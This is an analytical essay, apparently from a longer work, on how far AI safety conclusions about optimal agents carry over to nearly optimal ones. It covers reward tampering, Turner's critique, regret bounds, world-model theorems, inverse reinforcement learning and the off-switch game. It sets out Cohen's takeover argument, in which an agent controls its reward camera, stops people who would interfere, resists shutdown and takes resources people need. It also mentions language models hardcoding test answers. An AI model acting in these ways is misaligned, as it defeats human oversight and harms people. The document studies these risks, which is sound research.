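It is easy to prove a statement about an agent's objective and then repeat it as a claim about how agents tend to behave. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) keeps the two separate. It uses causal diagrams to find ways an agent could raise its reward by interfering with the reward process, for example by replacing the function that computes the reward. It avoids detailed assumptions about the agent, and adds that the goal of tampering matters mainly for systems capable enough to act on it.

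### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne on tampering with reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make a stronger claim about the same behavior. They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of the process that delivers its reward. They analyze "a formal idealized agent", so their argument is a good one to try the procedure on. Michael Cohen explained the argument's six assumptions in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

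In one thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Two models fit everything the agent has observed: in the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which favors the proximal model. An agent that maximizes reward then has a reason to control what the camera sees and to stop anyone who might interfere.

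| Assumption | Does it carry optimality? |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would | Partly: it requires skill at learning the environment, but not full knowledge of it |
| 2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Yes: its choices track expected reward |
| 3. The agent does not consider the distal model far more plausible from the start | No: this concerns the agent's initial leanings |
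| 4. Testing the two models is cheap | Mostly no: it depends on the environment and on how far ahead the agent plans |
| 5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it the power it needs | No: this concerns the environment |
| 6. An advanced agent would beat suboptimal opponents if winning is possible | Partly: it must outplay its opponents, but need not play perfectly |

Suppose the agent has the same beliefs but an arbitrary choice rule. The two models still fit the past data equally well. The argument first fails at the experiment, because an agent with an arbitrary rule may never test anything. But an agent needs very little rationality to run the test. Suppose a test uses up 1 unit of reward, the agent gives the proximal model a 10% chance, and acting on that model would bring 0.2 more reward per step for 1,000 steps. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20, and an agent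 would have to plan very badly to pass that up. Cohen's example of a test not worth making has odds of a billion to one and an agent that cares about only five more rewards. If each reward is at most 1, that test is worth no more than about five billionths.

Cohen allows that some advanced agents might not run the test. He designed a pessimistic agent that judges each course of action by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model predicts, so it avoids radically new actions. This agent still maximizes something, but changing what it maximizes is enough to break assumption 2. Assumption 3 fails for a chess program, since "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on planet Earth. In an online comment, Cohen adds that an agent with a long horizon would probably try tampering even if it considered the intended goal quite a bit more plausible, as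 long as it had to give up little to run the test.

Without the optimality assumption, the next step to fail is the one from the agent learning that the camera determines reward to the agent acting on that knowledge. An agent that chose its actions by an arbitrary rule could learn this and behave as before. Cohen fills the gap with assumption 2, and most of the dispute about his argument is over whether that assumption is justified.

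The last step, from wanting control to taking over the world, combines two claims that depend on optimality to different degrees. Cohen says that people would shut the agent down if they saw it tampering, so preventing a shutdown could be worth nearly all of its future reward. Even a fairly careless maximizer would notice a difference that large. But he also says that the agent would take any action that raised its chance of permanent maximal reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, such as protecting itself against a comet, which gains less than a millionth of the total. He worries that the agent would spend all available energy on such protection, leaving people none to grow food. This worry depends much more on exact maximization, because an agent indifferent to gains below one in a million would have no reason to take the last of the energy, though it might take it anyway.

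His interviewers asked whether somewhat less advanced agents would cause similar problems. Cohen doubted that the argument would apply to them, because an agent that can't take over the world gets shut off if it does anything that looks bad, so tampering is a poor way to earn long-term reward. If he is right, the conclusion fails below some level of power rather than weakening gradually as agents become less capable. Maximizing reward would lead to good behavior below that level and a takeover above it, so good behavior in weaker systems would be poor evidence about stronger ones.

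The paper's conclusion has a weaker and a stronger form. In the abstract, the agent "may conclude" that the reward signal itself is the goal, which gives it an incentive to intervene. This claim is about what the reward setup favors. In an article for the technology site The Decoder, the authors wrote that humanity would probably not survive if someone deployed such an agent. This stronger claim describes a tendency, and it requires the six assumptions to be likely for agents that people actually build.

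### Turner's objection

In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), Alex Turner argues that training an agent with reward does not generally make it pursue reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses to get the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting the reward.

He focuses on policy gradient methods, which train a network by adjusting it after it acts. In the simplest version, the update is

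θ ← θ + α × G × ∇ log π(a | s),

where θ stands for the network's weights, α is a small step size, and G is the reward that followed action a in state s. If G is positive, the update makes a more probable in s and, usually, in similar states. G only scales the change. The network needn't receive it as an input or represent it in any way.

Turner imagines someone who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is processing trash and cans, so the updates strengthen whatever led it to pick up trash. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. Turner asks why it would press the button itself, since doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of putting trash away, and everything it has learned favors putting trash away.

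Turner answers two arguments for the opposite view. The first is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy. He replies that the proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, and a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects for agents that get high reward. He replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, then training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive fitness but did not produce people who care mainly about fitness.

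Turner denies the component claim that the trained policy's choices track the reward function, on the grounds that training never visits some states, such as the one where the robot holds its own button. He accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he doubts that AIXI is the limiting form of any real system trained by reinforcement learning. This doubt applies Norton's question about limit systems to agents. If Turner is right, AIXI is a poor guide to trained systems, however capable they become.

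When his interviewers raised Turner's essay, Cohen answered that an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing, and that it can interfere with that observation. He also finds it hard to believe that a system could maximize reward far better than any person without trying to. He considers evolution a slow optimizer that learns only from real lives and has not yet adapted people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world, by contrast, can practice on situations that have never occurred.

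The first answer shows that a capable agent will learn where its reward comes from, but not that it will pursue reward by any available means. One of Cohen's critics compares the agent to a monk who correctly predicts that a drug would feel wonderful, but declines it because he knows it would make him care about the drug instead of what he cares about now. Another notes that a game player can want a high score without wanting to cheat to get it. Cohen has conceded that his wording of assumption 1 did not make clear that it implies deliberately modeling the origin of reward. He also argues that the agent's ultimate motive doesn't matter as long as it is trying to maximize reward. That is true, but Turner claims that agents usually aren't trying to maximize reward.

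The choice of algorithm matters too. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, reports Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments. Turner limits his case mainly to policy gradient methods, and suspects that the key factor is how much of a system's computation is search through options as it acts. It may also matter whether the system keeps learning. According to *Two Notions of a Goal*, an agent whose training has ended only chooses actions, while a continual learner also keeps adjusting what it aims for. Cohen's video game player has to keep revising its idea of the goal, so his argument fits continual learners better than systems with fixed aims.

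In 2025 Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had reasoned that early in training a system has learned nothing about reward, so training cannot strengthen any tendency to seek it. But a language model has been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard training won't produce it unless something specifically encourages it. Language models often find unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers to a software test into the program, but he distinguishes this from reward optimization. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models ever seek reward for its own sake.

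### The exchange with Richard Ngo

Turner had once defended reasoning from optimal policies, which his theorems on power-seeking describe. In an earlier online exchange, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, told him that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. Ngo argued that under the optimal policy for human reproduction, people would probably be born knowing arbitrarily large amounts of information, and that this tells us nothing about how people actually behave.

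Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimum, and that optimal behavior is easier to analyze than nearly optimal behavior. He granted in a footnote that the proofs cover tabular algorithms, which store a separate entry for each state and aren't used for real applications. Ngo answered that almost no interesting theoretical results hold for function approximators such as neural networks, so nearly all non-trivial agents lack such a proof. He called an optimal tabular policy a cheat sheet, which resembles skill only in very simple cases. He also didn't think one had to start from the optimum. He knew almost nothing about the best way to play the video game StarCraft, but he could still say that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world.

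They also argued over the physicist's joke about the spherical cow. Turner thought it was better to start with a spherical cow and add the differences that matter than to forbid spherical cows. Ngo replied that this model works only if the cow has infinite mass, and that such a cow would swallow the hill instead of rolling down it. He meant that optimality was too large a distortion to correct step by step.

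Turner then proposed a version without optimality. Let A be any algorithm that takes an environment M and a reward function R and produces a policy A(M, R). Its average return from state s is

∫ V_R^{A(M,R)}(s, γ) dF(R),

where V_R is the value of that policy under R, and F describes how likely each reward function is. This is the substitution procedure in general form, but nothing about shutdown follows from it until someone adds facts about A. Turner's candidate was that if even people can see that most goals are easier to achieve when an agent stays switched on, a more intelligent algorithm will see it too. He compared this to playing chess against Garry Kasparov, whose opening he couldn't predict but who surely wouldn't let him win in two moves. Ngo replied that the goals networks learn may be very different from the reward functions used to train them. Networks might turn out to be good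 at following rules and bad at planning toward outcomes, in which case they could earn high reward without ever learning to resist shutdown.

In a later note on the exchange, Turner wrote that he had been "very wrong to disagree" with Ngo. He called this a serious error that had made his work much less useful. He still finds the theorems interesting as results about an agent that plans toward its own goals, but not as results about optimal policies for the training reward function. So he kept the idea of an agent that chooses well by its own standards and gave up the claim that those standards are the training reward.

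### What the optimum still shows

A critic of Turner's later writing accepts that deep learning often fails to find the policy with the highest reward, but does not find this reassuring. Developers design these algorithms to maximize reward. If perfect training would produce a dangerous system, imperfect training is unlikely to produce one that is both safe and capable. The critic compares relying on these failures to expecting a rocket to reach the Moon because of errors left out of the equations.

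Another participant in that discussion thought the errors might cancel in particular cases. In the participant's example, a robot could earn enormous reward by hacking its own memory, but only through a sequence of actions that it would never hit on by chance. Training would never reward the sequence, and by the time the robot understood it, the robot might avoid it as many people avoid addictive drugs. The critic responded that a rocket doesn't land on Mars just because it misses the Moon, and that preventing one bad outcome likewise does nothing to select the good one.

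That seems right about the burden of proof. It doesn't show that the optimal policy predicts what the robot will do, because a rocket with faulty navigation probably won't reach its target either. But it gives the engineer a use for the result that survived her substitution, which is that the robot gets 4 more reward for ignoring the signal than for complying. If the signal sounds during training, further training may well push the robot toward ignoring it, and anyone who expects the robot to comply should explain what will prevent that. She can also raise the reward for complying from 5 to 10. She doesn't need to predict which policy training will find to know that ignoring the signal no longer gets more reward.

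## Replacing the best policy with a nearly best one

The engineer still needs a premise that connects the values of the robot's options with its choices. A mild one is that the robot is nearly optimal. This way of weakening optimality comes closest to McMullin's procedure, because changing a single number takes the model from the ideal agent to the realistic one, as changing the friction coefficient did for the falling stone.

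### Regret and Boltzmann choice

One such number is regret, the expected reward that a policy loses compared with the optimal policy:

ε = V\* − V^π.

(From here on, ε stands for regret, not the robot's chance of stopping by mistake.) An optimal policy has a regret of 0. A bound on regret allows any policy that loses at most ε, regardless of how the loss occurs.

Another such number is β in Boltzmann choice, a rule from statistical physics. The agent chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), so it chooses at random when β = 0 and approaches the optimal choice as β grows. If the robot's two options are worth 9 and 5, it ignores the signal with probability

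exp(9β) / (exp(9β) + exp(5β)) = 1/(1 + exp(−4β)),

which is 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 0.25 and 98% at β = 1.

Boltzmann choice is a much stronger assumption than low regret. Take an agent with β = 27.7. If its two options differ in value by 0.05, it takes the worse one 20% of the time and so loses 0.01 on average. If they differ by 0.5, it takes the worse one about once in a million choices. If we know only that an agent's regret is at most 0.01, it could take the worse option 20% of the time in the first case and 2% of the time in the second. Using β therefore assumes that large mistakes are exponentially rarer than small ones. A trained network with a blind spot violates this assumption, since it can make the same large mistake every time in one kind of situation and hardly any small mistakes elsewhere. The engineer would need evidence about the pattern of her robot's errors to use β, whereas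 to use regret she needs to know only how much value those errors lose in total.

### A bound from the value gap

Suppose the optimal policy shows some behavior, such as ignoring the signal. Let V₁ be the value of the best policy with that behavior and V₀ the value of the best policy without it. The value gap is g = V₁ − V₀, which for the robot is 9 − 5 = 4.

Now take any policy with regret ε, and let q be the probability that it omits the behavior. We can treat a policy that randomizes as a lottery over policies that don't, with a probability q of drawing one that omits the behavior. Those are worth at most V₀ and the others at most V₁, so

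V^π ≤ (1 − q)V₁ + qV₀ = V₁ − qg.

Since V₁ is the optimal value, the regret is at least qg, and therefore

q ≤ ε/g.

With a gap of 0.05 and a regret of 0.01, the policy omits the behavior at most 20% of the time. With a regret of 0.05, the bound is 100%, which gives no information. Improving the bound requires assuming more about the agent, because a policy that mixes the two best options reaches it exactly.

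The earlier robots show how loose the bound can be. The robot that stopped by mistake 10% of the time was better off complying, but complying gives it a regret of 4, at which the bound permits any behavior. The robot that stopped by mistake 5% of the time and ignored the signal had a regret of about 3.1. The bound allows a robot with that regret to comply up to 78% of the time, although this one never does. To guarantee that a robot ignores the signal at least 90% of the time, the engineer would have to show that its regret is at most 0.4, or about 4% of the optimal value.

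Still, this is the best kind of Galilean correction. The gap g depends only on the reward and the environment, so it can be calculated before training. As ε shrinks to zero, so does the permitted probability of an omission, and the limit property agrees with the limit system as long as g is positive.

### Rare and late situations

The bound uses the gap as it looks from the start of the agent's run, when it may be far smaller than the gap at the moment of choice. If a situation arises with probability p whatever the agent does first, and arises t steps into the run, a gap of g in that situation counts for only pγᵗg at the start. The probability of omitting the behavior when the situation arises is then at most

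ε/(pγᵗg).

A situation that arises with probability 0.001 and has a gap of 1 adds at most 0.001 to regret, so an agent with a regret of 0.01 could choose wrongly in it every time. Delay also reduces how much a mistake adds to regret. With a discount factor of 0.99, a gap of 0.05 that arises 200 steps later shrinks to 0.05 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.007, which is also less than 0.01.

Suppose the shutdown signal sounds at the start of one shift in a thousand, and the robot starts every other shift in Working. The optimal policy earns an average of 9.999 per shift. A robot that works perfectly but always complies with the signal earns 9.995. Both robots are nearly optimal by average reward, but they behave in opposite ways when the signal sounds, which is the only situation the engineer's theorem is about.

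*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into a theorem. Its example is a mouse rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. Let α be the share of training mazes in which the cheese is elsewhere, and let total reward run from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy within ε of the best in training pursues the corner perfectly after deployment. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of deployment mazes, and the policy gets at least 0.5 less reward than the best policy in each of those, it gets at least 0.45 less on average.

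The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained networks in three grid worlds. With ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese lay elsewhere in at least about 10% of the mazes. The threshold was about 1% in a second world, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, and about 10% in a third, where the mouse had to collect keys and open chests.

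Their remedy is to change which mazes the regret is averaged over. An adversary chooses the mazes on which the current policy has the most regret, and the policy trains on those. Any policy within ε of the best result against a perfect adversary has a regret of at most ε in every maze, which removes p from the denominator of the bound. The most flexible adversary they tried prevented the failure in all three worlds, even when only one training maze in 100,000 separated the goals. But that adversary used the exact regret, which a separate program computed by solving each maze. When it had to estimate regret from the rewards seen so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the world of keys and chests. The engineer also has to estimate regret for most real tasks, because regret is the distance from the best attainable reward, which nobody knows.

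### Near-rationality in economics

An agent with low regret in every situation may still act quite differently from an optimal agent if its options form a continuum. Suppose it chooses a number x and its payoff is −(x − x\*)², so that x\* is the best choice. A deviation of 0.1 from x\* lowers the payoff by 0.01, and a deviation of 0.01 lowers it by 0.0001. Any payoff with a smooth peak behaves like this near the peak, because the slope there is zero and the loss grows with the square of the deviation. Making the deviation ten times smaller therefore requires making the regret a hundred times smaller.

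The economists Akerlof and Yellen used this fact to explain business cycles. In their model, some firms keep their prices and wages unchanged after a shock to demand. Each of these firms suffers a second-order loss, which is proportional to the square of the shock, but the effect on real economic activity is first-order, or proportional to the shock itself. As shocks get smaller, a firm's reason to respond therefore shrinks faster than the effect on everyone else. Suppose, for example, that when firms don't respond to a shock of size s, each loses s² and output changes by s. With a shock of 0.1, each firm loses 0.01 and output changes by 0.1. With a shock of 0.01, each firm loses 0.0001 and output changes by 0.01.

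A standard conclusion about optimal firms can fail when some firms are only nearly optimal. In a fully classical economy, a rise in demand raises prices and leaves output unchanged. *Demand disturbances and aggregate fluctuations* shows that this need not hold in a competitive market if some fraction of firms expand hiring and production when demand rises, a strategy that costs them very little. Firms' payoffs hardly depend on output, so requiring their losses to be small only weakly limits how much output can change.

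The value gap also covers this case, once we specify how large a deviation matters. The gap between x\* and any choice at least d away is at least d², so an agent with regret ε deviates that far with probability at most ε/d². With a regret of 0.01, this bound is 4% for a deviation of 0.5, but 100% for a deviation of 0.1, which is no limit. If the robot's x is its driving speed and its reward leaves out the people who share the aisle, the engineer has to decide how large a change in speed would matter to them, because the robot's regret doesn't include their losses.

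### Causal models from nearly optimal decisions

Some theorems survive the move from optimal to nearly optimal agents very well. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked whether an agent that copes with changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. They represent this knowledge as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The network can be used to calculate what would happen after an intervention on any variable.

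Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision, which affects its payoff but not the surroundings that the payoff depends on, roughly like a doctor who sorts patients by risk. Other people then change the surroundings through local interventions, such as setting a variable to a fixed value or shifting it by a constant. They may also choose at random among several interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain. Richens and Everitt first assume that it responds optimally to every such change. They prove that, in almost all decision problems of this kind, its decisions then determine the whole causal network over the variables that influence its payoff. The exceptions require an exact numerical coincidence, such as a variable that changes the spread of the payoff but never its average.

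The method is to look for the mixtures of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. In a made-up example, an agent bets on whether a lamp it can't see is on, earning 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. Pressing a switch turns the lamp on with a probability of 0.8, which the investigator doesn't know and wants to find. She tells the agent that someone either pressed the switch, with probability m, or unscrewed the bulb. The lamp is then on with probability 0.8m, so an optimal agent changes its bet from "off" to "on" when this probability passes 0.5, at m = 0.625. By observing where the bet changes, the investigator can calculate the strength of the causal link between the switch and the lamp as 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

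Now suppose the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1. The two bets differ in value by |1.6m − 1|, so the agent may switch bets anywhere between m = 0.5625 and m = 0.6875. The investigator's estimate then lies between 0.73 and 0.89. If the regret is at most 0.01, the estimate lies between 0.79 and 0.81. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to the regret.

Richens and Everitt prove the same result in general. The error in the recovered probabilities is zero at zero regret and grows linearly while regret is small. As regret grows, weak causal links are the first to become undetectable. If pressing the switch raised the lamp's chance of being on only from 0.79 to 0.80, an agent with a regret of 0.1 could bet as if the switch did nothing, and the investigator could not tell whether the link exists. They also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies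 whose regret is linear in the model's error. In simulations with 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, they recovered networks from agents with various levels of regret and compared the errors with those of random guessing.

This is de-idealization as McMullin described it, with a correction of known size. It avoids the problem with rare situations because the regret bound holds in each altered environment separately, not on average over them. The premise is still demanding, because Richens and Everitt relaxed how well the agent must do in each environment but not how many environments it must do well in. These include the environments produced by every local intervention on every variable and by every mixture of those interventions. They expect that agents that can handle fewer changes would reveal part of the network.

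The theorem also doesn't cover agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as the warehouse robot. The researchers who proved it thought this restriction mainly simplified the proofs. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequential decisions in which actions change the agent's surroundings.

### World models from long-horizon goals

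*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward function. It has finitely many states and constant transition probabilities, and the agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. (The warehouse fails this last condition because the robot can't leave Off, so the engineer would have to add a way to switch it back on.) A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen at some point, then turn on the dishwasher in the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

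A bounded agent, in their definition, has a failure rate δ and a maximum depth n. For every goal ψ of depth at most n,

P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves ψ).

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 has to achieve it at least 72% of the time. The agent is also assumed not to randomize, but nothing is assumed about how it was trained or whether it plans.

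Such an agent's choices can be used to estimate the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent is offered a bet on N attempts at this transition. It can start with action a and win if at most k attempts succeed, or start with another action b and win if more than k succeed. Its first action reveals which side it has taken. The bet is repeated with k raised step by step until the agent switches to "at most k". An optimal agent switches when k reaches the median number of successes, which is close to NP, so P is estimated as (k − ½)/N, using the value of k at the switch.

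With N = 20 and a true probability of 0.3, the binomial distribution gives these results:

| Failure rate δ | Value of k at which the agent can first switch | Estimate of P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 0.275 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.275 |
| 0.5 | 5 to 7 | 0.225 to 0.325 |
| 0.9 | 3 to 9 | 0.125 to 0.425 |

An agent that fails 20% more often than necessary switches at the same point as a perfect one, because switching at any other point would raise its failure rate by more than 20%. In this case, the assumption of optimal behavior isn't needed to predict the switching point over a range of failure rates.

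The general guarantee is that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101 has an error of at most 0.075. With δ = 0.9, the error is at most 0.22 at the same depth and at most 0.075 at a depth of 901. Longer goals compensate for poor performance because, over many attempts, the number of successes is seldom far from its average, so a bet on the wrong side has almost no chance of succeeding. For small δ and large n, Richens and colleagues also derive a sharper error estimate of order δ/√n plus 1/n.

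This theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned about rare events. If P = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times P, so an agent can have these abilities without knowing that the transition ever happens. If the transition is a robot arm striking a person, the engineer wants it in the model more than any other.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each of several levels of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, and gave them goals with depths from 10 to 600. For agents with 500 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 at depth 10 and 0.155 at depth 600. For agents with 10,000 steps, it was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600.

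None of these agents satisfied the theorem's premise. At every depth they failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. But their average regret was low, and the algorithm still worked. This is encouraging for applying it to real systems, which will rarely have a low failure rate on every goal. However, the evidence is experimental, not a proof, and comes from one small environment. The agents were also built to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that a model can be recovered from an agent's choices, but not that agents without an explicit model have one. The leveling off at large depths is probably due to errors in the agents' own models, which more questioning could not remove.

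Richens and colleagues use "contain" to mean that the policy carries enough information to reconstruct the environment. The agent might not use that information to plan, and the result doesn't imply that the agent will choose any particular thing. For example, a robot that can handle long goals must encode what happens after it complies with a shutdown signal, even if it always complies.

The assumption that the agent doesn't randomize matters more than the assumption that it is good. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops it, and the proof then needs δ to be below ½. An agent that chooses its side of each bet by coin toss wins half the time, which is at least half of the best possible chance, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. Below ½, the error still shrinks to zero as the goals get longer, but more slowly.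 For P = 0.5 and a depth of 101, the error is at most about 0.12 when δ is 0.1 and about 0.18 when δ is 0.4.

A Boltzmann chooser does better than this suggests. If it chooses a side based on each side's chance of winning and then plays well, it picks the likelier winner more than half the time for any β above 0. Its more frequent choice therefore changes exactly where the two sides are equally likely to win. If β is small, the investigator would have to repeat each question very many times to detect this change.

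Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that don't see the full state, and showed that far simpler goals are enough. He warns that the extension to hidden states might fail if slow success counted for less, because his proof lets the agent wander at random until it happens to reach the right state. Wandering carries no penalty when goals have no deadline, but most reward functions discount delay. Ignoring delay is therefore a second idealization, which would have to be removed separately.

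Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at one-step goals, where it has to reach one of a set of states immediately after its first action, without its choices placing any limit on the transition probabilities. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If the left-hand door opens 90% of the time and the right-hand door 10%, it chooses the left, and it would do the same if the figures were 51% and 50%. Perfect performance at one-step goals therefore doesn't require a world model. But an agent that achieves long goals even a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have a fairly accurate one, provided it doesn't randomize. The theorem depends much more on the length and variety of the goals than on optimality.

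## Detecting conclusions that depend on perfect optimality

In the theorems on causal and world models, a small regret causes only a small error. Other conclusions hold for a perfectly optimal agent but fail for every imperfect agent, however close to optimal. An engineer can detect these conclusions by comparing a series of steadily better agents with the perfect agent at its limit, as Norton compared stretched solids with an infinite cylinder. The series and the perfect agent may agree, as with Norton's capsule; there may be no perfect agent to compare, as with his growing sphere; or the perfect agent may differ from all the agents that approach it, as with his ellipsoid.

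### Inferring a reward from choices

So far the engineer has reasoned from rewards to behavior. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning infer rewards from behavior, usually to learn what people want. To do this, they need a behavioral model, which is an assumption about how a person's rewards produce their choices. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), the most common models are optimality, Boltzmann choice, and causal entropy maximization, which is related to Boltzmann choice.

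Suppose an agent chooses between two options whose rewards differ by D, and takes the better one with probability P. Under Boltzmann choice, P = 1/(1 + exp(−βD)). An observer who knows β can solve this for D:

D = logit(P)/β, where logit(P) = ln(P/(1 − P)).

If β = 2 and P = 0.88, the difference D is ln(0.88/0.12)/2, or about 1.0. A perfect optimizer takes the better option every time, whether D is 0.001 or 1,000, so we can infer only the order of the options from its choices.

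As β grows, a Boltzmann chooser's behavior approaches the optimizer's, so the limit property and the limit system agree about behavior. But the choice probability determines D for every finite β and does not determine it for the optimizer, so the two disagree about whether D can be determined from choices, as they disagreed in the ellipsoid example.

In practice the information fades long before it disappears, because an observer has to estimate P from a finite number of choices. With n choices, the standard error of D is roughly 1/(β√(nP(1 − P))). For D = 1 this gives:

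| β | How often the agent takes the better option | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | about 510 |
| 2 | 88% | about 240 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 22,000 |
| 20 | all but 2 times in a billion | about 120 million |

An agent that makes a moderate number of mistakes is the easiest to learn from. Observing a nearly perfect agent is almost the same as observing a perfect one.

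The observer can learn more about the optimizer's preferences by changing its options. Suppose it likes A best, then B, then C. The observer offers it a choice between B and a lottery that gives A with probability m and C otherwise, and raises m until the agent switches to the lottery. If it switches at m = 0.7, then B's utility lies 70% of the way from C's to A's. Richens and Everitt's method also relies on switching points. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a more general result by Amin and Singh that someone who watches an optimal agent in a rich enough class of environments can recover its reward function up to an added constant and a positive scale factor, which don't affect what is optimal. The disagreement at the limit therefore comes from combining perfect optimality with a fixed pair of options.

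An observer who drops the assumption of optimality needs another assumption about how the agent chooses its policy, or she cannot infer its reward function from its behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by splitting an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy p(R). For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, since a planner can ignore its input and always produce the same policy. If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, the behavior she sees rules out no reward function.

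A robot that always complies with a shutdown signal might value compliance and plan well. It might instead hate compliance and reliably pick what it likes least, or value nothing and have a planner that produces compliance regardless. All three accounts predict the same behavior in every environment, so more observation can't show which is correct. If a second machine has to serve the robot's true reward function without knowing which it is, then whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under at least one candidate function will be at least half of the largest possible.

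Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to produce the policy, and the degenerate ones contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also adds very little length, so the explanation that the robot hates compliance is about as simple as the explanation that it values compliance. These comparisons depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions that don't come from observation, such as the judgments people often share about when someone is acting irrationally.

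The assumption of optimality isn't ineliminable here in Batterman's sense, because Boltzmann choice can replace it and does better with a fixed pair of options. But the observer still needs some model of behavior.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate looked for necessary and sufficient conditions under which an observer with a wrong model of the agent's behavior still reaches acceptable conclusions. In their 2024 paper, they asked how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one. They studied small changes to the observed policy and wrong values for the model's parameters. They don't expect anyone to find an exact model of human behavior.

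The formula for D shows why both matter. If the true β is 2 and the observer assumes 4, the differences she infers are half their true size, but their ratios are correct. The error is worse if β varies and the observer assumes that it doesn't. Suppose someone is careful at work (β = 4) and careless at home (β = 1), and cares equally about one decision in each place, with D = 0.5 for both. This person makes the better choice 88% of the time at work and 62% of the time at home. An observer who assumes β = 2 throughout infers differences of 1.0 and 0.25, and concludes that the person cares four times as much about the decision at work.

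Small errors in P have little effect on D in the middle of the range but a large effect when P is near 1. With β = 2, changing P from 0.880 to 0.881 raises D by about 0.005, while the even smaller change from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises D from 3.45 to 4.61.

### Deferring to a human

In the warehouse, the robot knew exactly what each outcome was worth, so it could learn nothing about that from the shutdown signal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that can learn from its off switch. The robot wants to maximize a human's utility but isn't sure whether the action it is considering would benefit her. It can act at once, which yields U, the action's value to her, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and let her decide whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

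A robot that doesn't wait for the human's decision can expect at most max(E[U], 0), by acting or switching itself off, whichever is better on average. If it waits and the human is perfectly rational, she allows the action exactly when U is positive, so the robot expects E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. The robot therefore never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it thinks U could be positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the reasoning is the same as in the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

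The result requires the human's decision to depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

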